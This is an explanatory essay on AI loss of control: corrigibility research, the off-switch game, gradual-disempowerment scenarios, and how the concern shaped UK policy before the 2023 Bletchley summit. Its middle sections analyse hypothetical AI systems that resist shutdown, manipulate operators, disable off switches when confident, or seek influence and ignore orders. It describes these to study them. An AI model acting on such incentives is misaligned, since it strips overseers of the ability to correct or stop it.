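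- it tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A system that obeys shutdown commands could still fail this definition, for example by persuading its operators never to give one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to block every attempt to fire them.

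Soares and colleagues analyzed a small part of this with a theoretical model. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It earns utility for its normal work if they don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do. If shutting down earns too little, the agent will try to prevent them from pressing it. If shutting down earns too much, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

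They therefore examined "utility indifference", a technique of Armstrong's that adjusts the agent's expected utility when someone presses the button to match what it would have expected without a press. The agent then shuts down when told to, and it won't sacrifice any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely.

But the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working either. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button takes any effort, the agent will leave that feature out, because it plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

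The compensation also gives the agent an incentive to get its button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The compensation for a press equals what the agent expects when there is no press. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the compensation is 10. The agent now expects 10 however the coin lands, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after bad news to make its programmers press the button.

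The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" also rejected the more obvious remedy of adding penalties for deception, since a clever agent would have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalties didn't cover. It concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution, even for a single shutdown button.

### How uncertainty changes the off-switch game

Russell proposed changing the objective itself. The machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as evidence about them. He and his Berkeley colleagues call this interaction an "assistance game". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, analysed the simplest version with an off switch.

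The players are a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It is considering an action and has three choices. It can bypass the human and act at once, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. Both players receive the action's value to the human if it goes ahead, and zero if the robot is switched off. The human knows whether the action is good for her, but the robot can only assign probabilities.

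Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot should leave its off switch alone.

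If the human makes the wrong choice one time in five, she allows the good action 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. Waiting is still the robot's best choice. Switching itself off would be better only if she made mistakes more than about 43% of the time.

The robot has no reason to wait once it is certain of the action's value. If that value is +10, the robot gets 10 by acting at once and cannot get more by asking. If the human errs one time in five, asking is worth only 8, and the robot should bypass her.

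| Robot's belief that the action is good | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

With these payoffs and a human who errs one time in five, a robot that is more than about 89% sure does better to act at once than to wait, as in the row for 95%.

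Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The crucial difference from the shutdown button is that the human's decision gives the robot information about the action. If she switches the robot off, the action was probably bad, and the robot aims to avoid bad actions. A robot that treated her decision as a random event would have no reason to wait for it.

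They accepted that waiting for a human's decision is sometimes wrong. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make a robot more deferential simply by making it less sure of everything, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. This would make the robot less useful, and the loss grew as it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later covered any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original's assumptions about both were "typically not realistic".

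Unlike robots of this kind, the frontier models discussed at Bletchley were trained to maximise a score based on people's preferences, which is close to the standard model. Russell predicted in 2022 that within a decade the field would return to systems built on logic and probability, in which a machine's uncertainty about its user's wishes could be an explicit part of the design. So far the leading developers have kept to large neural networks.

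### When the machine stops deferring

The off-switch result assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In the paper's example, an action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability. There is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the harmful action's value as +54.

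The faulty machine rates both versions of the action as good, so it carries on even when the human tells it to shut down. The error coincides with the harmful version in 5% of cases, and the human loses 50 in each, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

Carey argued that people want an off switch for when the rest of the design has gone wrong. In his example, a machine with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands did much better, with an average value of 0.9. But the faulty machine would bypass the point at which the command applied if it could find a way. He argued for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify separately, which the rest of the system would have no incentive to remove.

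Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, had already suggested a partial answer in 2017. A machine would obey during a trial period while checking how well its model predicted the human's choices, and would keep obeying if the predictions were poor. Carey replied that this check can fail too, because a machine that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action might predict the human's choices perfectly and then do the bad one.

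A machine that had learned enough could also stop deferring, without any programming error. The alignment website Arbital called this the "problem of fully updated deference", and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), one of several later studies of the game, cites it under that name. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related weakness. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. In the example with a human who errs one time in five, a robot that could learn the truth without penalty would get 6 by doing this and 3.2 by waiting for the human's decision.

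Soares and colleagues had objected to relying on uncertainty before anyone published the off-switch game. They described a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The machine would be willing to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people, because they want to change its goal of maximising satisfaction, and it has no uncertainty about that goal.

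Supporters of Russell's approach can reply that a machine that really knows what people want doesn't need an off switch, because it will do what they want anyway. They can also reply that even a machine with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack facts about the world that she has, so it still has a reason to listen to her. The second reply is stronger, but it applies only when the machine thinks she may know something it doesn't.

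Learning everything about a person's goals may also be hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a machine that infers a person's goal by watching her act. Suppose she wants tea, but the machine thinks she might be happy with any hot drink. Making tea fits both possibilities, so the machine stays unsure however rationally she behaves. This preserves some uncertainty, but the paper treats it as a flaw because it also limits how far she can correct the machine's view of what she wants.

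The objections do not refute the off-switch theorem, but they narrow its use considerably. The theorem describes how a well-designed machine would behave if its beliefs were sound, and it offers much less protection against a badly designed one. Even if everything works as intended, a machine that justifiably stops deferring to people is no longer under human control in the ordinary sense, much like Bostrom's superintelligence with perfectly chosen motives.

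### Russell's argument reaches the British public

In 2021, the BBC chose Russell to give the Reith Lectures, its annual radio series by a prominent thinker. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement, *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The announced lectures were to cover jobs, war and human behaviour, and Russell was to argue that people would have "less and less control over AI" if developers continued on their present course, even as AI affected their lives more.

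Russell gave the first of his four Reith Lectures at the Alan Turing Institute in the British Library. The last lecture was about human control of increasingly capable systems. UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) lists its broadcast date as 22 December 2021, 70 years after Turing had warned BBC listeners about the same thing and less than two years before the summit.

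Russell's part in the summit is harder to establish because the published list of attendees names no individuals, but his earlier language clearly resembles the government's. In the summary of his 2020 slides, Russell wrote that the standard model "leads to loss of human control" over increasingly intelligent systems, and listed misuse as a separate and "completely unsolved" problem. Three years later, the British government used nearly the same pair as its two headline risks. Officials did not necessarily take the pair from him, since other researchers drew the same distinction. Russell's slides also listed "overuse", his term for relying on machines too much, as a separate problem, whereas officials included the gradual handover of decisions to AI under loss of control.

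## Losing control gradually, without a machine takeover

Bostrom and Russell mostly pictured people facing a single machine that resists correction. Other researchers in the same circle thought people might lose control without any machine seizing it. In a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. Christiano was then at OpenAI, and in 2023 he joined the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce. He described two ways events could unfold if developers failed to make AI systems try to do what people want.

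### Getting what people can measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep using the ones that work. But Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Christiano argued that machine learning would give goals like the campaigner's a greater advantage over goals like Bob's, because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for any goal they can measure quickly.

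A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crimes or discourage people from reporting them. Software that searches for whatever brings the number down may well discourage reports and hide its failures. Christiano expected companies pursuing profit to end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators. Investors would own more and more on paper, but their advisers would persuade them that their money was having an effect when it wasn't.

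In Christiano's story, people notice some of this and choose better measures, just as a video site's engineers can change a recommender that promotes angry videos. That works for a while. Then the repairs become too complicated for people to make unaided, so people give the job to other systems, which also pursue something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer for a time.

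### Influence-seeking and correlated failure

Christiano's other story does involve systems with aims of their own. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because people will then rely on it. The score therefore doesn't distinguish it from a system that simply does its job. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. He saw one reason for hope in the fact that training changes a system in small steps, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

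This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems across the economy. At first they earn money and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, like an automated company that disappears with the money. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Eventually people depend on so much automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or cyber attack then causes a few failures, and other systems fail because the disruption creates conditions unlike those they learned in. By this point the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure". He also described a version without a visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

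The stories about measurement and influence roughly correspond to passive and active loss of control, a distinction that the British discussion paper adopted in 2023. In a passive loss, people can't reverse course because of the cost, their own lost skills, or other people who profit from the arrangement. In an active loss, a system hides, refuses or fights back when people try to reverse course.

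Only the story about measurement involves no hostile machines. The story about influence involves both kinds of loss of control, since influence-seeking systems could do little unless people had already put them in charge of companies and armies. Christiano saw no clear line between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that isn't pursuing the measure at all.

### Critch's production web

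Andrew Critch, a researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley, put competition between companies at the heart of the problem. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web", which develops as follows:

1. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can direct their staff for them.
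2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them follow.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade increasingly with one another, because they close deals fastest. With robotic factories, they can soon make everything they need without outside suppliers.
4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous payments. Goods become very cheap.
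5. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can prove harm in court, because competition law looks at what consumers pay, and they pay very little.
7. People finally agree that something is wrong, but they now depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

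A manager who refused the software at the start would have lost business to a rival who accepted it. A regulator who objected later would have had to explain why cheap goods were a problem. Customers also lose their influence, because companies that sell mainly to one another don't need their money.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting or closing a single company would achieve little if a competitor took its place, so he wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce the competitive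 pressure itself.

Five months before the Bletchley summit, Critch and Russell (2023) retold the production web story in *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is responsible for them. They put it under "diffusion of responsibility", separate from the criminal and military uses of AI that officials would call misuse. They also wrote that Russell's own simplified model, with one human and one machine, was not enough. Their real-world example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies together wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed that damage. In their best ending for the production web, people do shut it down, but doing so causes decades of hardship and possibly famine.

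The story is least convincing when the companies stop benefiting anyone, because they still have human owners, who presumably want to survive. If the software running a company did what its owners wanted, it would warn them that oxygen was running out. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were opaque products of training, which suggests ordinary misalignment. A board might also tell obedient software to stop consulting it because every consultation loses deals, even while wishing that all its rivals would slow down too. That explains how owners could lose touch with their companies, but not why they would let the competition continue until they starved, when keeping people alive would probably take only a small part of such a productive economy.

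### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned these stories into a general argument. Co-author David Krueger had earlier worked with Critch on *ARCHES*. The 2025 paper argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and this need protects people even when nobody is trying to protect them. If AI does the work, people lose that protection, and voting and striking become weaker too.

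Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence is that governments living on oil revenue instead of taxes have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position, and it would no longer need soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. They also noted that wages had made up about 60% of US output for over a century, so most people had money to spend because somebody needed their labour. Culture had a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. But an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

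Kulveit and colleagues argued that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to give everyone an income, would shift the burden to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for everything, while the state would hardly depend on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so losing control in one area makes losing it in the others more likely.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people may be rich but have a shrinking say, or absolute, where they can't secure basic necessities. Suppose people direct 99% of an economy and machines direct 1%. If the human part grows by 5% a year and the machine part by 20%, then after 40 years people direct seven times as much wealth as before. That would look like a great success on most ordinary measures, but people would now direct less than a third of the total.

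### Whether aligned systems would prevent it

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions why machines would direct any wealth on their own account. It accepts that people might stop earning wages but argues that some of them would still own the machines and receive the profits, and that governments could tax whatever the machines earned. Most people might lose their influence, but it would pass to a small number of owners and officials rather than to machines.

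The critic couldn't see how this small group would then lose power too, if its AI systems were truthful and obedient. The systems would warn the heads of the leading states and companies about what was coming, and a few dozen people could probably reach an agreement. The critic guessed that everyone losing power despite successful alignment was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The critic also thought that handing decisions to well-aligned systems might even be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

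Defenders of the thesis answer that cautious companies lose to less cautious competitors. In one example, two companies each have an aligned AI. The first tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The second gives the same order but insists that its staff stay in charge. If keeping staff in charge makes the second company any weaker, and only the stronger company survives, the first wins and no person runs it any more, even though neither AI did anything wrong. But the example assumes that the winner takes everything. Companies and countries that are slightly behind usually survive, so it matters a great deal how much human control weakens them, and nobody has measured that.

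The critic also tried to make the best case for the thesis. In this scenario, some 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering systems that play down distant dangers. People come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects, and the minority who insist on truthful advice gradually lose influence. The critic found this more convincing than expected. But the scenario depends on systems that are somewhat misaligned yet do not seek power, and the critic doubted that this middle state would last once millions of AI systems were working on alignment.

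If the critic is right, a few people would still be able to direct, correct and switch off the machines, but everybody else would not. Whether that fits the official category of "loss of control" depends on whose control the term refers to.

### Whether people would correct the drift

A slow change gives people time to react, and the critic suggested leaving much of the work until the problems appear, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he found hard to reconcile with history. He expected political movements, backlash and perhaps major conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they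 think is coming.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. People then lose the practice they need to challenge the results, even though they keep their votes and formal authority.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but resistance can fail. Christiano's story includes populist campaigns for reform that are mostly badly aimed. History has examples of resistance both failing and succeeding, and Critch and Russell used several. Oil and tobacco companies obstructed regulation for years. But because regulators knew what to test for, they could deal with lead in food, a slow harm that no consumer could detect in a single meal.

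### Ordinary dependence on technology

Few cities would survive long without electricity, but people don't usually call this dependence a loss of control, because they still decide what to use the electricity for. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguished AI from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks while people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sums are worth doing. The researchers thought AI could take over that judgment as well.

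In practice the boundary is hard to find. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Who's in Charge?* by searching 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. By their definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but no power, while someone who lets an AI script every message to a partner and later regrets it may have lost some power.

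Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from users who had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated those conversations more favorably than average. That fits Christiano's worry about measurement, since approval is easier to measure than a user's long-term interest. But the study is weak evidence about what happens to a whole society, because it covers individuals in single conversations. The researchers said that the loss described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be more permanent and more structural.

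### A wider category that is harder to measure

The gradual argument is attractive to officials. It applies at the lower threshold that British officials chose, because agents well short of superintelligence could displace people without being able to defeat them. Ministers can make the argument without talking about machines with hostile intentions, and it concerns matters that governments already handle, such as employment, competition and public administration. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from an American policy institute, predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases.

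But it also makes the category very wide. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes everything from a system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to gradual disempowerment. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the gradual loss of control happens through AI displacing human labour. On this view, mass automation belongs under one of the two headline risks at Bletchley, although the organisers had mostly set it aside. Unemployment figures would then count as evidence about loss of control, along with laboratory tests of self-copying.

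Kulveit and colleagues proposed several things to measure, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. They left open where the dangerous thresholds lie. A fall in the share of income that goes to wages could mean that people are losing influence, or that more of them live comfortably on dividends.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, requiring that people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Surveys and economic data might show the loss of influence, but permanence is a claim about the future. The most direct way to check it is to try to take control back. Success would show that the loss was not permanent, but failure would leave open whether a later attempt could succeed.

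## How the concern reached the British government, 2021 to 2023

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, deals mostly with investment, adoption and ordinary regulation, but one sentence near the end addresses misaligned AI. It states that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" it would mean for Britain and the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. The strategy does not describe what a non-aligned AGI might do or how people might lose control of it.

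The strategy then moved straight on to dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. But it also aimed to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". This pair is close to the two headline risks at Bletchley two years later, where one danger was also present and the other in the future. The strategy's commitments were modest. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, which published it, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety, and officials would ask security experts and leading researchers how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

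The government already listened to some of those researchers. Three months earlier, *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) had made recommendations on AI, biosecurity and how Britain manages extreme risks. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who estimated the risk of catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Angus Mercer had worked in a cabinet minister's office and now ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that published the report.

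Supporters of the think tank later credited *Future Proof* with the passage on AGI. Their claim fits the timing, but it is an inference. Officials credited the AI Council, an independent group of experts, with a "key role" in the strategy, and did not explain where the AGI passage came from.

In response, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Ord praised the government for taking the longer-term dangers seriously. They asked it to fund its commitments in the next spending review and offered their institutes' help. The Cambridge centre was soon advising on other policies too. On 27 September, days after the strategy came out and too late to influence it, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) answered a Cabinet Office consultation with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*. The centre's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*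 told ministers that Britain had world-class experts on extreme risks, named the centre and Ord's institute as examples, and recommended *Future Proof*. Officials who wanted advice on the subject were therefore hearing from a small group of people who recommended one another.

The strategy had promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022, but the government did not publish it until March 2023. Rappler summarised the plan as splitting responsibility for governing AI between existing regulators. The white paper gave the long-term danger little prominence, and its approach better suited other problems, such as software that reads scans, which a medical regulator can check. No regulator was responsible for a general-purpose system that people might be unable to correct. Officials had warned in 2021 that some issues could be left uncovered by any regulator.

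### Private briefings and public letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and executives and scientists were soon warning the government in person. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reconstructs several of these conversations from interviews with current and former officials and advisers, most of them anonymous. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House about their own products. The companies could not fully explain how their models worked or how dangerous they might be. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government.

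In early 2023, Altman met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and played him a convincing fake of Sunak's voice. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian pioneer of neural networks, told the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart that superintelligence carried huge risks. According to someone at that meeting, Hinton said Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do.

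Altman's fake voice demonstrated misuse, while Hinton's example and the executives' admission were closer to loss of control. One former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about something cruder, chatbots that "run amok and launch nuclear weapons". These accounts are recollections from about three years later, so they are better evidence that ministers heard the warnings than of the exact words used.

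The warnings became public in March 2023, the month of the white paper. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it. They asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and complained of "an out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" (quoted in Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). In that phrase the companies are out of control, which is closer to Andrew Critch's argument about competition than to Bostrom's about a single machine. Elon Musk signed, but few people at the leading AI companies did.

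In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*. He warned that God-like AI "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it (quoted in Longreads, 2023). Hogarth urged companies to spend more on alignment research, to cooperate instead of racing, and to accept some government oversight. He was not against the technology. He ended the essay by writing about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015, and said he understood why people want to believe in a superhuman intelligence that could cure cancer.

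Two months later, the government put Hogarth in charge of its own AI safety research. Of the public warnings that spring, his has the clearest link to the government, because he went on to run the team that tested the models. But when officials announced his appointment, they stressed his career as an investor and the annual report on AI he had co-written since 2018, and didn't mention the essay.

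### What Sunak could have known on 24 May

On 24 May 2023, two months after the white paper, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the joint statement that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

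TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after some polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he wanted to know why the three men had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The description matches a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. All three chief executives signed it, as did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, six days after the meeting.

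The meeting almost certainly took place on 24 May. The official statement gives that date, and TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech in London on 12 June. The March letter is an unlikely alternative, because few people at the leading companies signed it.

Sunak may have heard about the statement early. Roose reported that the organisers first showed it to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. The three chief executives could therefore have signed before 24 May, and somebody could have told Downing Street. TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, may instead have confused two conversations. The official record establishes only that Sunak and the executives discussed existential threats before the statement was public.

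TIME reports that Sunak used the meeting to invite the three men to the summit, which Britain was already planning. If that is correct, he cannot have got the idea from the public reaction to the extinction statement. That reaction did affect how people received his plan. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

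The government also can't have taken the words "loss of control" from the statement, which doesn't contain them. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, said he kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks could all sign. Someone who feared a terrorist with an engineered virus could sign it, and so could someone who feared a rogue superintelligence. Officials organising a meeting around the statement would have to decide which dangers it meant, and they needed specialists for that.

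### Sentinel and the Taskforce

The government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, a month before the Downing Street meeting. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge quantities of data. The money was originally meant to build "sovereign capabilities" in such models as well as guide safety research, according to Carter's *Chair of UK Gov’s Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*.

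In June, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, proposed a more ambitious project, a national laboratory provisionally called Sentinel that would "test, understand and control" advanced AI. Companies would hand over their code for inspection, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law. The laboratory would need strong security, partly to contain dangerous systems. It would also judge whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years, and could help coordinate a slowdown. Within five years it would become the technical "brain" of an international regulator.

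The proposal came too late to explain why the government set up the Taskforce, though the two had much in common, including outside technical leadership and unusual freedom for a public body. They differed greatly in scale. The institute argued that a laboratory too small to matter globally would be worse than none, and pointed out that DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with another part of Google. The Taskforce's entire initial budget was about a tenth of that annual figure.

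Officials named Hogarth chair of the Taskforce on 18 June. He was to report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled the team on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the companies had agreed to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. By then, officials were describing the Taskforce's main job for the coming months as safety research to prepare for the summit.

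In its first 11 weeks, the new team recruited an advisory board and professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and formed four research partnerships, according to the AI Security Institute's *First Progress Report*. BusinessCloud named the professors as Yarin Gal of Oxford, the first research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced seven board members on 7 September. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had written a post four years earlier about losing control of AI without a sudden takeover. Three of the seven were security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and one was a doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard.

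Christiano's Alignment Research Center became one of the Taskforce's partners. By 30 October, the team that would become the AI Safety Institute had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and "deceptive behaviour". The first two mostly concern misuse, while the third concerns whether a model might mislead the people testing it, the worry behind Bostrom's treacherous turn.

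The UK government also thanked Bengio and Christiano for reviewing its discussion paper on frontier AI, which explained loss of control to delegates. This is the most direct documented link between the research groups and official wording, though the reviewers only commented on the paper. The panel was fairly mixed and included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting predictions of runaway AI.

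Sunak appointed two personal representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to prepare the summit. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies. He was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and chair of ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research. Black was a former senior diplomat. Journalists later paid far more attention to Clifford.

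### The charge of undue influence

A week or two before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, accused the Taskforce of being too close to private interests. It published its findings in a Byline Times article, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which cited a Politico story making similar claims about Sunak's agenda. The accusation partly concerned effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and wealthy supporters have paid for much of the research on it.

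The Citizens listed about $2.3 million in grants to Krueger from organisations linked to the movement, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. He also shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later became an adviser to the Alignment Research Center.

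The links predated the Taskforce. By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given more than $2.8 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose *Future Proof* report came out just before the 2021 strategy. The same small group of funders had therefore supported people at both ends of the concern's route from Oxford to Downing Street.

This shows that a network existed and that its members had access to the government, but not that the money changed anyone's opinion. Christiano and Krueger were well-known alignment researchers, and a funder worried about AI would naturally choose people who shared the worry. The grants probably had more effect on which experts were available than on what those experts thought. When officials looked for specialists in a neglected subject, they found a field that these funders had helped to build, and few people in it dismissed the danger.

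The dates also limit how much of the government's concern can be attributed to the Taskforce's advisers. Ministers announced the summit's objectives on 4 September, three days before they published the names of the advisory board. Some members may have given informal advice earlier, but Sunak had been talking about existential threats since May. Anyone who argues that effective altruists captured the board also has to explain why it included three security officials.

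Byline Times asked the technology department what its conflict-of-interest rules meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The department did not respond, but its published position was that all appointments would follow its normal policy on conflicts. Hogarth had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe, though this did not address his opinions.

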